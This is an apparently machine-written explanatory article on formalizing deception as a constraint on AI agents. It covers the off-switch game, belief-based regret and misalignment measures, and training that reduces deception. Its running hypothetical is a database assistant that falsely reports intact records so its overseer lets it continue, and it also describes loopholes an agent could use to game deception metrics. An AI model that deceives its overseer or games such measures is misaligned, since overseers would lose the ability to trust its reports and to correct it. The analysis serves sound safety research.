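# Formal definitions of deception as constraints on sequential AI agents

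## What a non-deception constraint is and what the definitions disagree about

A non-deception constraint is a rule that excludes or penalizes all behavior that a given definition counts as deceptive. AI safety researchers study such rules for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and observe what happens before choosing the next step. Because these agents compute their choices, the rule must also be one that the agent or its designer can compute. Much of the work therefore consists of defining deception formally. The definitions draw on the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty, causal models, game theory and an older philosophical literature about lying, and they disagree on matters as basic as whether an honest mistake can be a deception.

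Take an assistant that updates a company's customer database overnight. In the morning it reports to an overseer, a person who can let it go on to the next stage or switch it off. On one night in five the update damages records. Going on is then worth −60 to the company, because the errors spread; with intact records it is worth 10, and switching off is worth 0. (These figures serve only as illustration.)

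*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simplified version of this situation. A robot is unsure of an action's value to a human. It can act at once and bypass the human, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human permits the action when its value is positive and switches the robot off otherwise. The paper proves that a robot whose only aim is the human's benefit never loses by waiting, and strictly gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. With the database figures, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 on average, switching itself off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human blocks the bad cases.

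The human in this game knows what the action is worth, but the overseer of the database knows only what the assistant reports. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left to future work the case where the human has uncertain information about the robot's plans. The assistant may also have a different aim from the robot's. If its training rewarded finished jobs, it gets more reward when the overseer lets it go on, even if it is doing damage. If it reports "records intact" every morning and the overseer believes it, the company is back at −4, the same as with no off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that a robot confident of what is best may do better to bypass a human who errs. Their example is a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler on board. The same reasoning could lead even a well-meaning assistant to slant its report.

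Instructing the assistant not to deceive is not enough, because its planner, the part that compares possible courses of action, works from a model of states, actions, observations and payoffs, and nothing in that model is labeled "deception". Someone has to supply a function that takes the assistant's conduct and the model and returns a yes or no, or an amount. People who agree that deception is bad would write different functions. They might disagree about whether the assistant deceives when it reports "intact" because its checking tool misread the disk, when it truthfully says that all automatic checks passed but knows that the checks skip the damaged table, or when it sends no report at all.

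### Hidden states and the overseer's belief

The usual model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and a reward for each state and action. Two sets of probabilities tie these together: T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action *a* turns state *s* into state *s′*, and O(o | s′, a), the chance of observing *o* once the world is in *s′*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent never sees the state itself. It keeps a belief *b*, a probability for each state, and after every step revises it by Bayes' rule:

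b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state the world may have moved to, the factor in front weights each state by how well it fits the observation, and ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for everything it may have observed.

The overseer can do the same calculation with the assistant's report as its observation. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) model a listener this way in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*. For each possible state, the listener multiplies its earlier belief by the probability it assigns to the speaker sending this message in that state. The speaker can assert, deny or omit each fact. Their "naïve" listener takes any stated fact to be true with probability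 1 − ε, for some small ε.

If ε is 0.1, the report "intact" lowers the overseer's probability of damage from 20% to 2.7%. After the report, the weight of damage is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the weight of intact records is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the probability of damage is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7%. The table gives the other cases, assuming that silence doesn't change the overseer's belief.

| Report | Probability of damage, for the overseer | Expected value of going on | Best decision for the overseer |
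| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "intact" | 2.7% | 8.1 | let it go on |
| none | 20% | −4 | switch off |
| "damaged" | 69% | −38.5 | switch off |

An assistant that reports "intact" every morning gives no information, and an overseer who knew its policy would still put the probability of damage at 20%. The overseer's estimate falls to 2.7% because it assumes the assistant is more honest than it is. Computing whether a report will mislead therefore requires a target model, which is an assumption about how the target (the person or system whose beliefs the agent affects) forms those beliefs and acts on them. The target model also determines what the overseer infers from silence. If the overseer expects a report on nine out of ten good mornings and on no bad ones, silence raises the probability of damage to 0.2/0.28, about 71%, and no longer hides the damage.

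### Several decision-makers in one causal graph

A POMDP has one decision-maker and treats everyone else as part of the environment. Several of the proposals use structural causal games to represent an overseer who also makes choices and to analyze what would have happened otherwise. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines these games as graphs of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Chance variables stand for facts that no player controls, such as the damage. Decision variables stand for the players' choices, here the report and the overseer's response, and each player has utility variables for its payoffs. The arrows into a decision show what the player knows when it decides. In the database example, one arrow runs from the damage to the report and another from the report to the overseer's response. No arrow runs from the damage to the response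 because the overseer does not observe the damage directly.

All the randomness comes from background factors outside the players' control. A setting is one complete draw of these factors, such as one particular night with its disk fault and misread sensor. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in a closely related model with a single agent. A setting and the policies together fix every outcome. Policies in that model are deterministic, and an agent that needs to randomise gets a private random seed as another background factor.

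An intervention replaces the rule that determines a variable and leaves the other rules unchanged. Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps. Suppose the assistant reported "intact" and the overseer let it continue. To find out what the overseer would have done if the report had been "damaged", we first update the probabilities of the settings given what happened, then replace the report, and finally run the model forward with the overseer's policy unchanged. In this example, the overseer switches the assistant off. We can also add the missing arrow that lets the overseer observe the truth, and ask what it would have done had it known.

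The Nash equilibrium is the standard way to model how players adapt to one another. A policy is a best response if no other policy would give the player a higher payoff, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response. Hammond and colleagues illustrate their models with a job market in which a worker is either hard-working or lazy, and the firm sees only whether the worker went to university. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university lowers it by 1 for a hard-working worker and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard-working worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, and loses 1 if it rejects a hard-working one.

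Suppose the firm hires only graduates. Both kinds of worker then do best to go to university, since 5 − 2 is still better than nothing, and the firm does best to hire graduates as long as at least a third of workers are hard-working. This is an equilibrium in which lazy and hard-working workers send the same signal. If the firm knows the policies, it holds no false belief, because it knows that a degree doesn't show whether a worker is hard-working. A definition that requires a false belief therefore doesn't count this as deception, although the firm would turn the lazy applicants away if it could see temperament.

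### The philosophical definition and its disputes

James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys the older debate. On the traditional definition it gives, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A lie requires a statement that the speaker disbelieves, and it is still a lie if nobody falls for it. Deception has to succeed, but it doesn't require a statement. For example, a householder can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday. A true statement can also deceive. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. The report that all automatic checks passed is another example of deceiving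 with a true statement.

Philosophers dispute nearly every clause of this definition, and three of the disputes matter most for a constraint. One is whether deception must be intentional. Suppose a woman tells a friend about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but the friend thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers accept that she has deceived him by accident. Many others hold that deception must be intentional, and use "mislead" for the wider class that includes accidents. This dispute determines whether the assistant with the misread disk has broken the rule.

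Definitions of deception disagree about whether the deceiver must believe the claim is false. Suppose that Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe and convinces Gertrude that it is, when in fact it is dangerous. On the traditional definition he has not deceived her, because he did not believe the claim was false. The philosopher Thomas Carson's variant counts this as deception, because it requires only that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true. The case is relevant to language models, which can produce a confident sentence when nothing else in their behaviour shows that they believe it to be true or false.

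The dispute about silence goes back to Chisholm and Feehan's *The intent to deceive* (1977). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they distinguish eight forms of deception and require intention for none of them. One can cause a person to acquire a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true belief or miss a true belief, or one can merely allow any of these to happen. Sakama and Caminada's *The Many Faces of Deception* (2010) later turned their distinction between deception by commission and by omission into definitions in a formal logic of action and belief. Mahon reports an objection to the four forms that involve losing or missing a true belief. On this view, keeping a person ignorant is not deceiving them. Someone who does not know the capital of Estonia is ignorant, while someone who thinks it is Riga is mistaken.

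The full list of eight can't be used as a constraint because every agent leaves its target without some true belief, so no policy would pass. The narrow traditional definition is hard to apply because it requires a designer to establish what a machine intends and believes.

### A definition by benefit to the signaller

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, drop intention and borrow from biologists' accounts of animal signals. A signaller sends a signal, and the receiver forms a belief and acts. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

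- the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, in the short or long term, directly or indirectly;
- the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief, perhaps under some model of limited rationality;
- the belief is out of line with what the signaller itself believes.

This definition is attractive because an experimenter can check much of it from outside the model. Strategic silence also counts. Chen and colleagues distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model produces unfounded content because it lacks ability, by looking for three signs of strategy. The signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the signaller, it recurs in similar situations, and it demonstrably affects what the receiver believes and does and what the signaller gains.

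The last condition compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's, whereas elsewhere the survey refers simply to false beliefs. A story by Sartre that Mahon uses shows the difference. A prisoner, asked where his comrade is hiding, names the cemetery, which he thinks is false. By chance the comrade is there, and the guards arrest him and let the prisoner go. The guards' belief was true, so on the traditional definition the prisoner did not deceive them about the hiding place. He did deceive them by the survey's three conditions, because he gained, they acted sensibly on what they believed, and their belief differed from his. When the assistant misreads the disk and sincerely reports "intact", the overseer's belief is false but matches the assistant's, so the last condition fails.

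The definition removes intention but still needs the signaller's beliefs, and its conditions as written also count some honest signals as deception. Suppose the assistant warns of damage, but the overseer does not believe the warning and lets the assistant continue. All three conditions hold even though the warning is honest, because the assistant gains, the overseer acts rationally on its own belief, and that belief differs from the assistant's. Chen and colleagues clearly do not want this result, since they ask in their commentary whether the signal *induces* the belief. But "induces" means that the belief would have been different otherwise, and the conditions do not specify what "otherwise" means.

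### What the conduct is compared with, and what is judged

The reference policy is the alternative conduct with which one compares the agent's own. Ward and colleagues build a set of reference policies into their definition of intention, following earlier work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. In the database example, the choice of reference policy practically settles the dispute about silence. If the records are damaged, the false report "intact" leaves the overseer assigning a 2.7% probability to damage. Silence would have left that probability at 20%, and an honest report would have raised it to 69%. The false report therefore moves the overseer 17 points away from the truth compared with silence, and about 66 points compared with an honest report. Silence itself does no harm when silence is the reference, but it does 49 points of harm when honest reporting is. A designer who picks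 a reference policy for convenience therefore still takes a side in the dispute between Mahon's objector and Chisholm and Feehan.

Definitions also differ in whether they apply to a single act, such as one morning's report, or to a policy. The assistant that always reports "intact" tells the truth four mornings in five. A test that checks single reports for falsehood flags only the false one, but a test of the policy can flag all five, because the reports do not depend on what happened. The results can reverse when an honest assistant relies on an unreliable sensor. An occasional report then fails the first test because it is false and misleads the overseer, while the policy can pass the second because it brings the overseer closer to the truth overall.

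A definition can also be based on incentives, which depend on the agent's situation and exist before it chooses a policy. Ward and colleagues distinguish these from intentions, which concern the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would make some alternative policy just as good for it. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if its control over that variable would make the best available policies do better or worse. Such an incentive requires a chain of arrows from the agent's decision through that variable to the agent's payoff. If the designers give the assistant the same payoff whether or not the overseer lets it go on, they remove the chain through the overseer's response, and with it the incentive to influence that response. The assistant might still report falsehoods out of habits acquired in training,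 and a rule about incentives would not cover this. Conversely, an assistant may have a strong incentive to mislead and still report honestly.

### From a definition to a constraint

A definition of deception becomes a constraint only once someone decides how to weigh it against the agent's task. Suppose the assistant earns 1 each morning it may continue and 0 when the overseer stops it, sees any damage without error, and is judged by a definition that counts false reports. Always reporting "intact" then earns 1 a morning with an average of 0.2 false reports, while honest reporting earns an average of 0.8 with none.

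A penalty subtracts the expected amount of deception, multiplied by a weight, from the reward. In the example, honesty becomes the better choice once the weight exceeds 1. If a finished job earned 10 instead, the weight would have to exceed 10, so under any fixed weight, deception is still the better choice when the stakes are high enough. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a language model with a similar method, using a reward based on the gap between the listener's beliefs and the truth. They report 77.6% less deception than in other instruction-tuned models, a large reduction that still left some deception.

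A constraint can limit the expected amount of deception, and the agent then maximises its reward within that limit. If the limit is 0.05 false reports a morning, the assistant gets the most reward, 0.85, by lying on a quarter of the bad mornings. That uses the whole limit, and because the limit applies only to the average, it doesn't stop the assistant from lying on the mornings when lies do the most damage.

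A hard ban excludes every policy that could ever produce a deceptive act, whatever the reward. A strict priority order among goals ranks policies by how little they deceive and uses the reward only to break ties. In the example, both select honest reporting. They are less attractive if the sensor errs on, say, one morning in a hundred. If the assistant can only claim "intact", claim "damaged" or say nothing, silence is the only policy that never produces a false report. Both the ban and the priority order therefore select silence, and the overseer switches the assistant off every morning. A penalty with a weight of 2 would have kept the assistant working and reporting honestly, with a score of about 0.77, compared with 0.6 for always reporting "intact". If the definition also counts silence as deceptive, the ban permits no policy, while the priority order still selects whichever policy deceives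 least.

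## Definitions by harm to the listener's payoff or beliefs

*Defining Deception in Decision Making* (Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues, 2024) defines deception by the harm an exchange does to the listener's payoff or to the accuracy of its beliefs, regardless of the speaker's intention. The paper rejects the simplest definition, which would count false statements, because every speaker has to leave something out and even true statements can give a false impression. A false statement can also bring a badly misinformed listener closer to the truth, or lead the listener to act in a way that better serves its own goals.

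### A planning problem that includes the listener's beliefs

In their example of a house sale, Sam, the seller, knows the house and can tell Luca about some of its features. Luca starts with a prior belief, revises it by Bayes' rule after each message, and then decides whether to sign up for a showing by choosing the action with the highest expected reward.

What Luca learns from a message depends on what he assumes about Sam's policy. If he thinks Sam mentions a garage only when there is one, he concludes from the word "garage" that the house has one, but if he thinks sellers mention a garage whatever the house is like, he learns nothing from the word.

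Abdulhai and colleagues call Sam's side of the exchange a communication POMDP. Each state consists of the state of the world, Luca's current belief about it, and the policy that Luca assumes Sam follows. Sam's actions are messages, and his observations are Luca's actions. Sam sees the house itself, but he has to infer from Luca's actions what Luca believes and how far Luca trusts him.

A message changes the state because it changes Luca's belief, and Sam's reward depends on what Luca then does. A planner that solves this problem for a seller who earns money from visitors will find the most persuasive message, whether or not it is true, so the designer has to add a separate term for deception. The paper's ethics statement warns that the same formalism could be dangerous in deceptive advertising.

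### What the listener loses by listening

The separate term is regret, which compares what the listener earns after the exchange with what it would have earned on its prior belief:

Regret = Σₜ E[r_L(s, aₜ) if Luca acts on b⁰] − Σₜ E[r_L(s, aₜ) if Luca acts on bᵗ]

Here *s* is the true state, r_L is Luca's reward, aₜ is his action at step *t*, b⁰ is his prior belief, and bᵗ is his belief after the messages up to that step. E is the average over any randomness in the two policies.

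The published equation subtracts the sums in the opposite order, so regret is positive when the listener gains. This contradicts the accompanying text, where the speaker is deceptive when regret is positive, altruistic when it is negative and neutral when it is zero. The formula above reverses the published subtraction to match the text, which fits the ordinary meaning of regret. From here on, positive regret means harm to the listener.

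For example, suppose a visit is worth 3 to Luca if the house has a garage and −2 if it doesn't, and staying home is worth 0. He will go if he thinks a garage is more than 40% likely. Sam's house has a basement but no garage. Luca initially thinks a garage is 30% likely and a basement 50% likely. He doesn't care about the basement, and he assumes each of Sam's statements is true with probability 0.9.

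The formula gives task regret when the reward is Luca's payoff. Abdulhai and colleagues get belief regret from the same formula by using the accuracy of the listener's beliefs as the reward. In the table, belief regret is the increase in the total distance between Luca's probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for features the house has and 0 for features it lacks.

| What Sam says | Luca's new probability | Luca's decision | Task regret | Belief regret |
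| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It has a garage" (false) | garage 79% | goes | 2 | 0.49 |
| "It has no basement" (false) | basement 10% | stays home | 0 | 0.40 |
| "It has no garage" (true) | garage 5% | stays home | 0 | −0.25 |
| nothing | unchanged | stays home | 0 | 0 |

The lie about the basement makes Luca's beliefs less accurate without lowering his payoff. A hint that raised his probability of a garage from 30% to 38% would do the same, since he would still stay home. A constraint that counts only task regret permits both. This may be acceptable for a single sale, but an overseer who makes many decisions could later rely on a false belief that was harmless when it arose.

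A constraint on task regret also permits lies that benefit the listener. If Luca enjoys a false compliment, and his reward includes that enjoyment, the task regret is negative. An agent under this constraint could lie whenever it calculated that the listener would be better off. The exemption is large because the agent or its designer makes that calculation. An assistant confident that its overseer would wrongly switch it off could use the exemption to justify a false report.

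Some true statements count as deceptive. A 2025 follow-up paper by Abdulhai and colleagues describes a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. The buyer infers that it also has many bedrooms, which he needs, and goes to see a house without them. In another example, a seller calls a small house big, and the buyer correctly concludes that it has many bedrooms, so the lie improves his estimate of what matters most to him. Both examples depend on correlations between features. The 2025 experiments left out such correlations because human annotators would have found the resulting deception hard to judge reliably.

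The two kinds of regret can therefore give opposite results for the same conversation. The 2024 paper by Abdulhai and colleagues ends by asking whether it is deception if a listener's beliefs become slightly worse overall while those relevant to the task improve, and it leaves the question open. Anyone who wants a constraint has to answer this question, at least by choosing how much weight to give each belief.

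Because task regret is measured against what the listener would have done on his prior belief, it can be zero even when a false report helps him keep a false belief. Suppose Luca already thinks that a garage is 60% likely, so he would visit anyway and lose 2. If Sam falsely confirms the garage, Luca still visits and loses 2, so task regret is zero. The prior also stays fixed for the whole exchange. If a false report stops an overseer from inspecting the database, the formula leaves out the lost inspection unless the designer models what the overseer would have learned.

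*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), a paper on games in which players reason to different depths about one another, instead compares the victim's decision with that of a player who reasons deeply enough to see through the bluff. That player would have recognized Sam's confirmation as a bluff and stayed home, so Sam's lie has a regret of 2 under this comparison. The comparison covers lies that merely confirm a mistake, but the designer must also model a listener who reasons more deeply than the real one.

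### How the 2024 definition compares with human ratings

To find out whether regret matches what people call deception, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 50 users to rate speakers from 1 to 5. Each user saw ten exchanges in each of three situations (the house sale, a nutritionist advising a patient, and small talk between two colleagues), for a total of 1,500 rated interactions. The formalism determined what the speaker conveyed, and a language model turned it into natural text. The table gives the correlations with the human ratings.

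| Situation | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined regret | GPT-4 as rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief regret matches people's judgments of deception better than task regret does in all three situations, and adding payoffs to it does little to improve the match in the house sale. People seem to care more about whether a speaker leaves someone with false beliefs than about how much those beliefs reduce that person's payoff.

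The combined figures need more caution because Abdulhai and colleagues chose the weights for combined regret by regression on human labels, the kind of data they wanted to explain. They don't report the weights or a test on new situations. Even with fitted weights, the correlation of 0.37 for nutrition advice corresponds to about 14% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 49% for the house sale. They suggest that people had trouble telling what the patient would infer. If so, a designer couldn't assume that a constraint that matches people's judgments about house sales would also match their judgments about medical advice.

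### Belief misalignment

In their 2025 paper Abdulhai and colleagues drop payoffs and measure only beliefs. They describe the world as a list of facts φ, each true (1) or false (0), and define *belief misalignment* as the change in distance between the listener's beliefs and that list:

misalignment = (1/n) × (‖φ − bⁿ‖₁ − ‖φ − b⁰‖₁)

The bars stand for the sum, over all the facts, of the distance between belief and truth. The speaker says *n* things, and b⁰ and bⁿ are the listener's beliefs before the first and after the last. A positive result means that the conversation moved the listener further from the truth.

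Since the formula uses only the listener's first and last beliefs, an agent cannot lower its score by misleading the listener and then correcting the false belief. But a lie corrected before the end does not raise the score either. This is harmless if the listener decides only at the end, as the buyer does here, but an overseer who approves a job in stages may act on the lie before the agent corrects it. The auditor in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, instead records each misleading event and separately marks whether a later correction resolved it.

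The formula has two loopholes that let an agent lower its score. Dividing by *n* means that a lie in a conversation of ten utterances counts half as much as the same lie in a conversation of five, so adding utterances lowers the score. The sum over facts also lets corrected beliefs offset false ones. A seller who corrects a buyer's mistakes about the basement and the backyard can then lie about the garage and still score below zero. Abdulhai and colleagues refer to features that the listener cares about, but the formula gives every feature the same weight.

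They compare belief misalignment with four other measures. Three rely on a language model as a judge, which decides whether each utterance is deceptive, how deceptive it is on a scale from 1 to 5, or whether it is false. The fourth is "deceptive regret", which they attribute to the 2024 paper:

deceptive regret = (1/n) × Σₜ ‖bᵗ − bᵗ⁻¹‖₁

Deceptive regret adds up how far the listener's beliefs move at each step. The formula doesn't include the truth φ, so it measures only the size of the change. An honest speaker who teaches the listener a lot therefore gets a high score. In one of the paper's examples, a seller tells the truth about all five features of a house to a buyer who started out believing that the house had every one of them. The buyer ends with no false beliefs and misalignment is −0.667, but deceptive regret is 2, near the top of its usual range of 0 to 2.5.

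The 2024 regret measure did not have this fault, because it compared the listener's results before and after the conversation. With accuracy as the reward, it measured whether the listener's beliefs became more or less correct. If accuracy is measured by distance from φ at the end of the conversation, belief regret equals belief misalignment except for the division by *n*. The 2025 measure therefore nearly restates the earlier belief regret, and the comparison between the two papers' measures actually uses a weaker substitute for the 2024 regret.

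For that comparison, 20 annotators rated dialogues on a scale from 1 to 5, with 15 dialogues from each of four tasks: a house showing, nutrition advice, a charity appeal and a bargaining game over books, hats and balls. Belief misalignment correlated with the ratings at 0.788, deceptive regret at 0.738, and the three judge-based measures at between 0.584 and 0.672. With 60 dialogues, a rough 95% interval around 0.788 runs from 0.67 to 0.87, so the lead over deceptive regret could easily be due to chance. Belief misalignment also did surprisingly well for a measure that ignores the direction of a belief change. The sample may have contained few conversations like the one with the honest seller, where that direction is decisive.

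### How the experiments estimate beliefs

The formal listener in the 2025 paper is the naïve one, which trusts nearly everything it is told and treats omitted facts as no evidence either way. In the experiments, language models played both sides of each conversation. The researchers then asked a language model for its best guess at the listener's beliefs, as a single integer for each feature, instead of calculating them from this rule. These integers don't capture partial shifts in belief. A buyer who goes from 10% to 45% confidence may show no change, while one who goes from 45% to 55% may count as fully persuaded.

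A language model can pick up implications that the naïve rule misses. In one example, a user asks a support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen. It doesn't, and the agent never says it does, but praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The naïve rule treats this as an omission and leaves the user's belief unchanged. Abdulhai and colleagues record the user as believing by the end that the laptop has a touchscreen, and the conversation gets a high misalignment score of 0.6, although the judge-based count of deceptive utterances is zero.

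The estimates can also be plainly wrong. In the paper's main example of deception by omission, a charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and does not have a team of the size the donor imagines. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the example's misalignment score of 0.25 to these omissions. But their list of the donor's beliefs shows that the donor held both false beliefs before the worker spoke, so neither adds to the score. The score comes from two other false beliefs that the donor supposedly forms during the conversation. One is that the charity has high administrative costs, and the other is that it does not plan a community kitchen, even though the worker spent the whole conversation describing the kitchen it plans.

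The nutrition example has a similar problem. The patient starts with correct beliefs about all five methods of gaining energy. After the nutritionist's first reply, which is about protein, the estimated beliefs change to exactly match the list of methods the patient *likes*. By the end, according to the estimates, the patient doubts that exercise helps, although the nutritionist has truthfully recommended it. The estimating model seems to have reported the patient's preferences as beliefs. These are only two conversations, but the paper includes them to show the measure working.

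In the house task, the researchers told some sellers to lie about the house and others to be honest. For five of the eight models, the sellers told to be honest had higher misalignment scores, which raises the question of whether the scores measure deception. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models told to be truthful overcompensate with disclaimers and caveats. That may be part of the explanation, but errors in the estimated beliefs would also explain the result, and a designer should rule them out before training an agent on these scores.

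The listener's competence also affects these measures. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that misalignment overstates deception when a listener reads too much into a small cue, and understates it when the listener resists being persuaded. A related definition in the forum post *formalizing deception 1* has the same problem. It counts observations as deceptive if more of them make the listener more likely to decide wrongly. The post notes that this gives strange results in a toy example and should work better for a fairly skilled poker player, whose good decisions depend on an accurate idea of when the opponent is bluffing.

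### Training a seller to mislead less

Abdulhai and colleagues first measured eight models without any instruction to deceive. Further training to follow instructions, the usual way to make a model safer, had mixed effects. It raised the larger Llama 3.1 model's misalignment on the house task from 0.20 to 0.67, but lowered the smaller one's misalignment on nutrition advice from 0.44 to 0.13. The researchers conclude that such training discourages misinformation when accuracy helps with the task, but often increases deception when misleading the other side helps. Their best-known figure, deception in about 26% of dialogue turns, matches the judge's count of deceptive utterances averaged over the four tasks and is not a misalignment score.

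They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the house task with about 9,700 pairs of dialogues and tested it on another 2,400. The table compares several of their methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example dialogues, and the filtered version uses a selection of them. KTO, REINFORCE and PPO adjust the model according to a score.

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
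| Llama 3-8B-Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, filtered | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| REINFORCE, against misalignment | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO gave the best result, the 77.6% reduction reported in the paper's abstract. The PPO seller's task reward is about a quarter lower than the instruction-tuned model's. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice, though it would probably be significant to a company that pays for sales. Training for honesty may not explain all of the loss, since the task reward of the KTO model trained only for task reward also fell to 0.40. Filtered fine-tuning is perhaps the more useful result, because it halved misalignment with almost no loss of task reward.

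The paper rescales its raw scores to lie between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.11 doesn't mean that the seller deceives 11% of the time. On the house task, the raw scores ran from about −1, where the buyer learns a lot, to 0.5. A conversation that leaves the buyer as well informed as before has a raw score of 0. This becomes 0.67 if the rescaling stretches the observed range evenly, or 0.5 if it uses the formula's theoretical limits, which are symmetric around zero. Either way, a seller scoring 0.49 would not, on average, have left buyers worse informed, and the training would mainly have taught it to inform them better.

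A constraint that forbids positive misalignment allows the agent to stay silent, because silence scores zero. Unlike the constraint, a penalty proportional to the same measure encourages the agent to volunteer information that corrects the listener's mistakes, because the penalty becomes a bonus when misalignment is negative.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about the systems in use in late 2026. *Deception in Dialogue*, the version of the work listed at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, has the same headline numbers. The method could be applied to newer models, though a more capable seller may be better at finding statements that cause errors in the belief estimator.

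### An agent that always says the same thing

The database example shows a difference between the two measures that does not appear in the house sale. If the assistant reports "intact" every morning, the naïve overseer's probability of damage falls from 20% to 2.7% each time. This moves the overseer's belief 0.17 further from the truth when the records are damaged and 0.17 closer when they are intact. The records are intact four times as often as they are damaged, so average misalignment is −0.10. The assistant therefore counts as informative, even though its reports do not depend on the state of the records.

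Task regret gives the opposite verdict. The overseer earns 0 without a report and −4 on average with this one, so regret is 4.

The fault is in how misalignment measures distance. When distances are averaged without squaring, a listener gets the best average score by being certain of whichever state is more likely, so a speaker can improve the score by making the listener overconfident. Squaring each distance before averaging fixes this case. The average squared distance is 0.16 under the overseer's prior belief and 0.19 when the assistant always reports "intact", which correctly shows that the reports make the overseer's belief less accurate. A designer could also require misalignment to stay below a limit in each state, and the assistant would fail that requirement on the bad mornings.

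### Honest mistakes and intention

Neither measure depends on why the speaker said something. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes honesty from truthfulness with the example of a referee who wrongly believes there was a bribe. His call is honest because it matches his belief, but it isn't truthful. Under belief misalignment, the call would still count as deceptive if others believed it.

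In both papers by Abdulhai and colleagues, the speaker sees the true state, so honest mistakes cannot arise in their models. If the agent relies on a faulty sensor, the calculated misalignment depends on who calculates it. A trainer who later learns the truth will find positive misalignment on each night when the assistant misread a damaged disk and reported "intact", so a penalty in training counts honest mistakes. A rule inside the assistant's planner permits them, because the planner has only its own beliefs to use, and according to those beliefs the sincere report brings the overseer closer to the truth.

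Counting honest errors in belief misalignment isn't necessarily bad. If the checking tool is wrong one night in ten, honest reports still reduce the overseer's average distance from the truth from 0.32 to 0.15. The trainer's penalty is therefore lower for reporting than for silence, and lower with a better tool than with a worse one. The problem is treating a high score as evidence that the agent is scheming. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) uses the term "behavioral deception" for misleading output that comes from training dynamics or statistical regularities rather than from pursuing an outcome that benefits from deception. Belief misalignment counts both kinds of misleading output together, although an engineer would probably treat them differently.

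There are still good reasons to leave intention out of the definition. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that telling strategic deception from simpler behavior requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals. They argue that such claims are difficult to establish at best, and that for current language models there may be no determinate answer as to whether they are true. For example, models trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears might be deceiving strategically or might have acquired something like a reflex.

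Newer auditing methods go further in the same direction. *ASSERT* (2026), a pipeline for auditing generative AI, treats conversational deception as material misrepresentation, and rejects a definition by intent because a transcript doesn't reveal intent. It compares what the system conveyed with documents, tool outputs and other designated facts, so an auditor doesn't have to estimate anyone's beliefs. *AgentDecept* similarly checks an agent's reports against the record of what it did, and doesn't count a faithfully reported tool error as deceptive. Both avoid the strange belief estimates in the charity and nutrition examples, but they lose some of the regret definition's appeal because a statement can match the record and still mislead a particular listener.

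Both measures also leave out the speaker's gain, so they would count an agent that misleads its target to no one's advantage. The definition in *AI Deception* requires an actual or potential benefit to the signaller. Leaving out this requirement makes a constraint easier to enforce, because nobody has to work out what the agent stood to gain.

### Silence and listeners who know better

If the listener is naïve, silence leaves all its beliefs unchanged, so task regret, belief regret and misalignment are all zero, no matter how important the missing fact is or how easily the agent could have supplied it. This result comes from the choice of target model, and the communication POMDP allows others.

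Suppose Luca expects an honest seller to mention a missing garage nine times in ten, and to say nothing when there is a garage. Sam's silence now raises Luca's probability of a garage from 30% to 81%. Luca goes to the showing and loses 2, so Sam's silence has the same task regret as the lie in the table. A designer who uses the naïve model has therefore decided in advance that silence is permissible, which is a mistake if the real overseer interprets silence as good news. Errors of this kind affect most of the other definitions too.

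Listeners can also learn to discount what they hear. A listener with a correct prior and model of the speaker's policy cannot lose on average by listening, because it can ignore the message. Average task regret is then zero or negative, even if the speaker constantly says false things.

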